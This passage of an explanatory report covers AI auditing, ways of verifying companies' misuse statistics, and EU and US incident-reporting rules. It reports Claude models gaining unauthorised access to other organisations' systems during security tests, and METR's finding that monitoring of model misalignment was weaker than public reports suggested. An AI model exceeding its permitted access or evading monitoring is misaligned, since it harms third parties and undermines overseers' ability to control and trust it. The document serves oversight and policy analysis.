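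An audit can also be correct about one system but misleading about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor might examine the well-protected public chatbot while employees use an internal tool with wider permissions and weaker controls. Or the company might change a filter's settings a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company and to state the conditions under which a finding remains valid, so that it lapses automatically if those conditions change.

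Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they describe as very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The leading developers could easily afford these audits, but a startup might not be able to. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

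The proposals for protecting confidentiality come mostly from other industries. When two companies plan a merger, they often let a "clean team" study sensitive records separately from the people who set prices or strategy. An AI company could similarly have auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops, and let only some of them see the most sensitive material. Auditors would sign nondisclosure agreements and be liable for breaches. If even this would expose too much, an AI system could summarise the records, but the auditors would need some way to check the summary.

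The secure workspace should also prevent the company from watching the auditors' tests, because employees who can see the tests can adjust the system to pass them. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. Otherwise, a company could get a clean report by showing the auditor only its best records.

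### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what private access adds. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). In the section on misalignment, it argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considered most likely. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

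Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

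The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could report this conclusion without publishing details that might have helped a person or a model evade the monitoring. Readers therefore know that the public report was too reassuring about monitoring, but they cannot judge by how much.

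Private access can also expose ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's February report covered the risk that its models might automate research and development, relying partly on a survey of how employees used them. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader with only the published summary could not have found. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

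By November METR had much deeper access, but the redactions had become a larger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said other developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable for safety as well as for Anthropic's business, but the redactions prevent the public from examining METR's conclusions.

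In one case the public wording was misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have revealed hardly anything more to a rival. An auditor can therefore help the public by correcting a sentence, without releasing any data.

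This difference affected the main conclusion. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find problems in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out some it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's review, and found a fourth incident among them.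 The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These incidents happened in tests, not in customers' use of Claude, but a company asked to hand over its deployment logs could make similar discoveries.

### Researcher access under European law

Anthropic chose the researchers in its pilot and gave METR access voluntarily. By contrast, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media companies and other large online platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers when a regulator makes a reasoned request. The rule applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

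To qualify, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the data they request. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or what platforms do to reduce those risks. Researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

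The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform is established decides whether researchers get access. For many of the largest companies, that country is Ireland. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, which may give an initial opinion. A platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator in the platform's country rules on the dispute.

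The route for vetted researchers opened on October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. They let the coordinator require a secure environment for sensitive data, and they oblige platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Researchers need the overview because they cannot request records they don't know exist. AI companies could publish similar lists at very little risk. For example, a company could disclose that it keeps counts of banned accounts by country and reason, without giving the counts.

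Companies have resisted even simpler forms of access. A separate part of Article 40 lets researchers study data that is already public on a platform. Days before the vetted route opened, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases are only indirect evidence about how the vetted route works, because they concern public data. By December 2026 that route had been open for little more than a year, which is a short time to vet a project, obtain the data, analyse it and publish the results.

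The Act may cover some chatbots, although it was not written for them. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. A similar rule for AI would need to protect the data more strictly, because people tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. For most questions, researchers could use grouped results, and an auditor could read the small sample of conversations needed to check those results.

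The main lesson for AI is that it matters who decides whether researchers get access. A company that dislikes an applicant's question can decline to take part in a voluntary pilot, but under Article 40 it has to persuade a regulator.

### Who accredits auditors, and who pays them

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular fields, since someone who can test a fraud filter may know nothing about pathogens. Few organisations would have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for the result.

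Somebody also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A demanding programme could at first leave too few accredited auditors for the companies that need them, but a lax one would give official approval to weak audits.

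For now, companies largely choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria, which include expertise in testing frontier models. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them.

Payment is a harder problem because an auditor that depends on one client's fees has a reason not to upset that client. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. This works for one non-profit with other funding, but it probably would not support enough auditors for a whole industry.

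Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules as the level of assurance rises. At AAL-2, auditors would need several sources of revenue and would have to disclose the terms of their engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. For example, an independent body could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Accounting offers no ready model for this, since listed companies still generally pay their auditors.

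### Whether the company may edit the report

Companies have legitimate reasons to read an audit report before publication, because the auditor may have misunderstood a system or included a detail that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company a structured way to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions.

METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. For the misalignment review, Anthropic could have redacted any passage or vetoed publication. It did neither, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change during the company's review. But readers would not know if a company had used such a veto to block a critical review.

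On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, but it can require redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

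The right to disclose redactions is probably more useful to the public than a promise to redact little. A reader who knows that most of the key evidence is missing can discount the published argument. Disclosing redactions also makes a nearly complete report more credible. In the report on its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

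An auditor's public report should therefore give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, along with who paid for the audit and what the company could change. In the fraud case, the auditor might report that the filter failed for six weeks because nobody read the alerts, that it examined all the accounts involved, and that the repaired filter blocked most reworded versions of the prompt. It would leave out the prompt and the versions that still worked. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

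### Can auditors be captured?

Sceptics doubt that any of this makes an auditor independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and has only powers that Anthropic could revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access.

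METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. The field is small, and people who understand frontier models have often worked or studied alongside those who build them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors. These would help with conflicts that arise from job changes, but would do little about those that arise from friendships.

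METR's published record is some evidence that it has not been captured. METR found a miscounted survey answer, judged one report's evidence inadequate, and warned that monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and a captured auditor would probably have been gentler. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of these reviews, and outsiders cannot tell what a tougher reviewer would have concluded from the same private evidence. The best test would be to give the same material to a second, unconnected team. Brundage and colleagues require several independent teams only at AAL-4, but a second opinion on one disputed finding would cost far less than a full audit at that level.

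The complaint about staffing is also hard to dismiss. The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic's offices in October can check only a small part of what the company's AI agents do. They can use AI tools to search the rest, but if those tools are Anthropic's models, the team depends on the systems it is assessing.

Only a law can fully prevent companies from revoking an auditor's access at will. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Until such rules apply, the main penalty for dismissing an auditor is embarrassment, which clear terms agreed in advance would increase. If the contract let the auditor announce that its access had ended, and why, the company could not quietly replace it with a more agreeable one.

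### Can auditors keep secrets?

Auditors are attractive targets for spies and criminals because they may hold several companies' secrets. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because a careless reply can reveal a great deal. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something can help an outsider narrow down what it does have.

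METR also restricts its devices, monitors its systems for intrusion and arranges security tests at least once a year. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a standard security assessment that covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time. A Type II assessment would also test whether those controls worked over a period of months.

Working on the company's premises reduces the risk further, because the most sensitive files never have to leave. People can still remember what they read, which is a particular concern when competitors share an auditor, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in METR's pilot. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that each auditor sees only part of a company's operations.

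Dividing the work also has a drawback. An auditor who has seen incident files from two companies might notice that the same trick worked against both, but separate teams would miss this if they didn't talk to each other. METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, except in official reports. The rule protects its clients, but it means the outsiders who know most about these companies are often the least free to discuss them.

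## How can a figure be checked by people who may not see the data behind it?

Suppose the company with the fraud ring publicly claims that at most 0.1% of conversations with its chatbot involve writing fake bank messages. Anyone with the full log could check this, but the log holds millions of private conversations, and even an auditor may be allowed to read only a few.

The claim must first be worded so that someone can check it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows from professional auditing the principle that, before looking at any records, the parties should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company could satisfy this by claiming that at most 0.1% of conversations in its consumer app in October broke version 3 of its fraud policy,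 as judged by trained readers of the server log.

A company also needs to choose its unit before it sees the results, because otherwise it would probably choose the one that gave the smaller number. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

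### Reading a random sample

The simplest check is for an auditor to read conversations picked at random. If the true rate of misuse is p, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 conversations, that is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So an auditor who reads 3,000 conversations and finds no misuse can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

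A sample of 3,000 conversations is enough whether the log holds a million or a billion. Reading them at three minutes each would take 150 hours.

However, this test would fail many honest companies. If the true rate were 0.05%, half what the company claims, a sample of 3,000 conversations would still contain at least one case 78% of the time. One case raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, so the checker could no longer confirm the claim. With 20,000 conversations, the checker could accept up to 12 cases and the company would pass about four times in five, but somebody would have to read nearly seven times as many conversations.

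The parties also have to agree that the sample will be drawn only once. Otherwise, a company whose true rate was exactly 0.1% could secretly run the test 14 times and have about an even chance of getting at least one clean sample.

Readers make mistakes too, especially when a request for a fake bank message looks like a request for a real one. If they recognise only 80% of the cases they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports an upper limit of about 0.125%. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) similarly advise people reviewing studies of medicines to ask how rigorously the researchers looked for side effects, because researchers who look carefully report more of them.

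### When a classifier does the counting

Companies usually count misuse with an automated classifier, which can process every conversation but makes errors that matter a lot when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations actually involve the fraud, a rate of 0.1%.

| Share of misuse the classifier catches | Share of harmless chats it wrongly flags | Correct flags | False flags | Reported rate |
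|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 200 | 10 | 0.02% |

A classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless chat in a thousand nearly doubles the reported rate, and more than half of its flags are false. The classifier in the last row should worry a checker more, because a company using it could have a true rate of almost 0.5% and still report 0.1%. The company could get this result without lying, by setting the classifier to flag only the most obvious cases.

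If the checker knows the classifier's error rates, there is a standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, and r is the share of misuse it catches. In the first row, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on f. If f were 0.15%, the same report would imply a true rate of about 0.04%, and if f were 0.05%, it would imply about 0.16%. Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points would take roughly 96,000 harmless conversations checked by hand.

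The correction does not work when a classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that when an AI judge reports a rate of 0%, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without independent human data.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to find rare violations, used at Pinterest. The company picks risky-looking posts more often, then gives them less weight in the estimate. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much, so the estimate stays unbiased. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained six to eleven times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. An AI model labels the posts, and people check a random subset of its labels. The system has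 run daily for over a year, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

A chatbot company could adopt nearly all of this, but outsiders still couldn't check the figure unless someone independent drew the sample and checked the labels. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential.

### Fixing the log before the draw

Sampling works only if the company cannot tidy the log first. A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of the log without revealing them.

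1. The company adds some random characters to each conversation and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The company publishes the final fingerprint and the number of conversations.
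3. Only then does the checker choose 3,000 entries, ideally using random numbers that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw.
4. The company hands over those conversations with the other fingerprints needed to recompute the published one. For a log of 100 million conversations, each would need 27, which take up less than a kilobyte.

If the company has altered a conversation, the fingerprints won't match. If it has deleted a conversation, it can't produce it when asked, and the checker can count it as misuse. Suppose the true misuse rate is 0.3% and the company deletes every conversation involving misuse after publishing the fingerprint. The checker would ask for about nine of the deleted conversations on average, and the chance of asking for none is about 1 in 8,000. Some conversations would be missing because users deleted them, so the parties would need a way to distinguish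 those from conversations the company deleted.

Commitments take little computing power and are well tested. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, which uses the same kind of tree to record billions of the certificates that let browsers recognise genuine websites. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for AI systems that assess grant applications. No major AI company appears to publish such fingerprints for its chat logs.

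A commitment cannot show that the log was complete when the company committed to it. If the company never recorded the fraud ring's conversations, every fingerprint will still match. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) says that an event nobody wrote down "leaves nothing for a verifier to check". Zhao proves this by imagining two worlds, one in which the company behaved well and one in which it misbehaved and left the misbehaviour out of its log. The log is the same in both, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart.

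Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the records of AI agents. The software running the agents kept a log protected by a chain of hashes. Checking that chain exposed none of the 28, but a log kept outside the software exposed all of them.

Checkers therefore need a record that the company does not write. If a separate cloud provider hosts the chatbot, they could compare its count of requests with the log to see whether entries are missing. An auditor could also plant conversations from ordinary-looking accounts and check that they appear in the log. If the company had left out 1% of conversations at random, at least one of 300 planted conversations would be missing 95% of the time. A dishonest company would more likely leave out suspicious conversations, so some of the planted ones should look like fraud. Those conversations would also help measure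 how much misuse the classifier catches.

### Counting inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In a process called attestation, the chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can compare with that of the software they approved. The AI company could load its log into an enclave, the checker could load a classifier, and the enclave would output only the total.

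This would prove that the approved program produced the figure from the data it received. If the program first checked the data against a published commitment, it would also prove that the company had used the committed log. It would not prove that the log was complete or that the classifier was accurate.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has run the main pilots for AI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot it ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The partners tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, using both as stand-ins for confidential material. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which computing took 71 seconds.

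A more realistic test followed in 2026. On August 27, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that such enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, which would add less than $2.50 to the cost of a Clio run on 100,000 conversations. Legal agreements and code review cost much more.

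The pilot also required more trust than the design is supposed to need. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, outsiders could not fully reproduce some of the system software, and Google's own service helped verify the attestation. In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. A check on the 0.1% claim should use an enclave run by someone other than the company making the claim.

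The 2026 pilot tested a model rather than usage logs, but the method could probably handle logs too. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists earlier pilots and partnerships with Twitter, Reddit and Meta, which hold large amounts of user data. This suggests that platforms are interested, but it is not evidence that anyone has successfully audited a misuse rate.

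### Protecting users with noise

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal about any one person. The company adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any single conversation were missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E, a method M must satisfy:

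Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. A company could meet that standard by adding noise that usually changes a count by three or less. A count of 1,000 in a million might become 1,002, which would barely affect the 0.1% rate, but the same noise would make a count of four almost useless. Protecting a user who had 50 conversations would take 50 times as much noise, which could move the count of 1,000 by 150.

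Differential privacy could let a company safely publish more detail, such as the misuse rate for each month or country, which would give outsiders more to compare. It doesn't show that the figures are true, because a company can also add noise to a false number.

Liu and colleagues at Google Research applied differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations like those Clio produces. Their system, Urania, adds noise to the size of each group, drops groups that look too small, and writes its summaries only from keywords on a fixed list. The summaries lose some detail as a result. Annamalai and colleagues, who attacked Clio, found differential privacy much more promising than having an AI model review summaries for privacy leaks, because the model missed even serious ones. They also warn that Urania protects single conversations, so someone who chats often may have less protection.

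### Proving a count without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind friend has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. A guesser would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so if you manage it, he can be almost sure that the balls differ, but he still won't know which one is red.

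The AI company could use the same principle to prove that a particular classifier, applied to every conversation in the committed log, flagged at most 0.1% of them. The checker would not have to trust a chip maker or see any conversations. But as with the enclave, the log might be incomplete and the classifier might be poor.

The main obstacle is that proving a large language model ran correctly takes far more computing than running it, so nobody could do this for millions of conversations. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for auditing AI systems with such proofs and recommend full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks on demand. It would take less computing to have people or an enclave label the conversations, then use a proof only to show that the labels were added up correctly. There seems to be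 no published pilot on a chatbot company's usage logs.

### Signatures, penalties and whistleblowers

Technical checks are weakest at showing whether the log is complete, but people inside the company may know. A named executive could therefore be required to sign a statement that the log covers every conversation in the stated period and that nobody changed the classifier to improve the figure. Chief executives of American listed companies already certify their companies' accounts in a similar way. Signing gives the executive a reason to ask questions and makes it harder to blame a false figure on a misunderstanding, though it doesn't guarantee that the figure is true.

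Penalties deter false statements better when the chance of getting caught is higher. If a false figure saves a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the lie unprofitable. If better checks raised the chance to 50%, the fine would only have to exceed $20 million. Penalties for honest errors should be much lower, or companies will stop publishing estimates.

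Whistleblowers can reveal things that no commitment or enclave would detect, such as an instruction to stop logging one product. If an employee remembers a conversation that should be in the log, an auditor can look for it there rather than rely on the employee's word. Confidentiality agreements would have to allow such reports, and the employee would need protection from dismissal. A whistleblower may be mistaken or have seen only part of the system, so auditors should check any accusation against the records.

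### Comparing what each audience was told

A company may report versions of the same figure to the public, auditors, regulators, investors and business customers. If it tells the public that misuse is at most 0.1% but gives its regulator an estimate of 0.3% for the same period and definition, someone who sees both can ask why. The difference may be subtler, as it was between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research.

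Nobody can compare versions of the report if each audience sees only its own. A company could publish a fingerprint of its full report, which would let the auditor and the regulator confirm that they had received the same document. If the company built that fingerprint from separate fingerprints of each section, the public could also confirm that a published section came unchanged from the full report.

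Many differences will have innocent explanations. The company may have given one audience a figure for the share of users and another a figure for the share of messages, or it may have improved its classifier between the two reports. OpenAI gave this kind of reason when it warned that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with its earlier ones.

Checkers need records from someone else to catch a company that gives everyone the same false figure, because comparing versions will not expose it. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm's AI agent logged three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. A person using the same account might have sent the fourth, but the auditor knew from the mismatch which email to investigate.

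## What must AI companies tell regulators, and who else sees it?

A company that gives every audience the same false figure is easier to catch if someone can demand its records. Regulators in the European Union and three American states have some of that power or will soon. The laws that grant it also determine who else sees each fact. A company must publish some facts at once, while others stay with one agency or reach the public a year later without the company's name.

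### The European documentation form

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Because the Act is broad, the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way.

Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a company that signs the Code documents each model when it puts it on the market. It can do this by filling in the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which shows whether each item is for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or downstream providers (the EU's term for downstream developers).

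Only downstream providers receive their items automatically, and the company must normally answer their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office must request information, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to keep the information confidential. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it but doesn't require them to.

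Some audiences receive the same fact at different levels of precision. If a model has 73 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the AI Office can learn that figure, while national authorities and downstream providers learn only that it lies between 50 and 100 billion. The AI Office can also see, to two significant figures, how much computing power the company used in training, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude. The same approach would suit usage figures well. A company could tell the AI Office how many conversations about health it handled last quarter and give everyone else a range.

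But the form's 36 labelled items, which range from the company's legal name to the energy used in training, include no record of how people have used the model since its release. The closest items are the company's distribution channels, the model's intended uses, and the computing power the model needs for a benchmark task. An authority with every item could learn that a company intends its model for translation and programming, but not how many people ask it for medical advice.

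This is partly because companies have little usage to record when a model first goes on the market. But they must keep the documentation up to date for as long as they offer the model, so the Commission could easily have included a few items for them to complete later.

### What the AI Office learns about the most advanced models

Companies with the most advanced models have further duties under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. Each company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, and may redact it only where a national security law requires it. The report must cover the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing or overseeing other models. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable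 models at least every six months.

That is the closest any of these rules comes to a general duty to report deployment facts. But the wording is loose enough that a company could probably satisfy it with either a paragraph about its main customers or detailed statistics.

The company has to update the report sooner if a near miss or a change in how people use the model undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses even though they do not count as serious incidents under the Act.

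The public receives much less. Companies publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must give a high-level description of the safeguards and the risk assessment results, but it need not include the account of how people use the model.

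Companies must report serious incidents on a separate timetable that depends on the harm. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

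The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company responded. The company adds information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed. It must also describe any pattern of near misses that seems connected. Reporting in stages is sensible when deadlines fall before anyone understands the cause.

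Lawyers have found some gaps in these rules. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting template lacks the clear field one would expect for showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. More seriously, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. In the fraud ring case, the company could argue either way about whether the bank customers' losses were "serious harm to property".

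### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws: *California SB 53* (2025, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

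California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

All three laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new model. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The transparency report lists seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Like the European form, the list does not include how people actually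 use the model.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, but an investigator could later compare the two versions.

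Developers report critical safety incidents to the state rather than the public. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois's rule is nearly identical. In all three states, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

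When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company finds strong evidence on March 1 that its AI agent, acting without supervision, carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, and its investigation confirms this on March 10. The company would have to tell New York and Illinois by March 4 and the AI Office by March 6, but it could argue that California's deadline was March 25. A company that offers its model nationwide has to meet the shortest deadline, so California's 15 days will matter less from January.

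These laws set a very high threshold for reporting. The fraud ring would almost certainly fall below it, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion. Even the theft of a frontier model counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If a foreign government copied a company's model and did nothing visible with it, these laws would not require the company to report the theft, but the European Code would normally require a report within five days.

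A report to a state can also be very short. It must give the date of the event, explain why the event qualifies, and describe it in a "short and plain statement". In at least California and New York, it must also indicate whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model.

Journalists cannot obtain these reports through public records laws, but officials can pass them to other parts of government. In California and Illinois, officials must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. In New York, considering those risks is optional. None of the three laws names other developers as recipients, even though a reported weakness may also exist in those developers' models, where they may be the only ones able to fix it.

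The states also receive summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. Agencies must restrict these summaries to certain staff. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that California added the reporting duty in a later version of its bill. Officials can use the summaries to learn about internal use that customers cannot see, but they receive only the company's own analysis, which may not cover how much of its code AI agents write or how much of that code anyone reviews.

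Each state will combine the incidents it has reviewed into an anonymised annual report to its governor and legislature. California is due to start in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. With such a high threshold, a report may cover only one incident, so removing the company's name will do little to hide its identity. The totals may also be hard to interpret. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and these laws don't settle the question.

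### Who receives an Illinois audit

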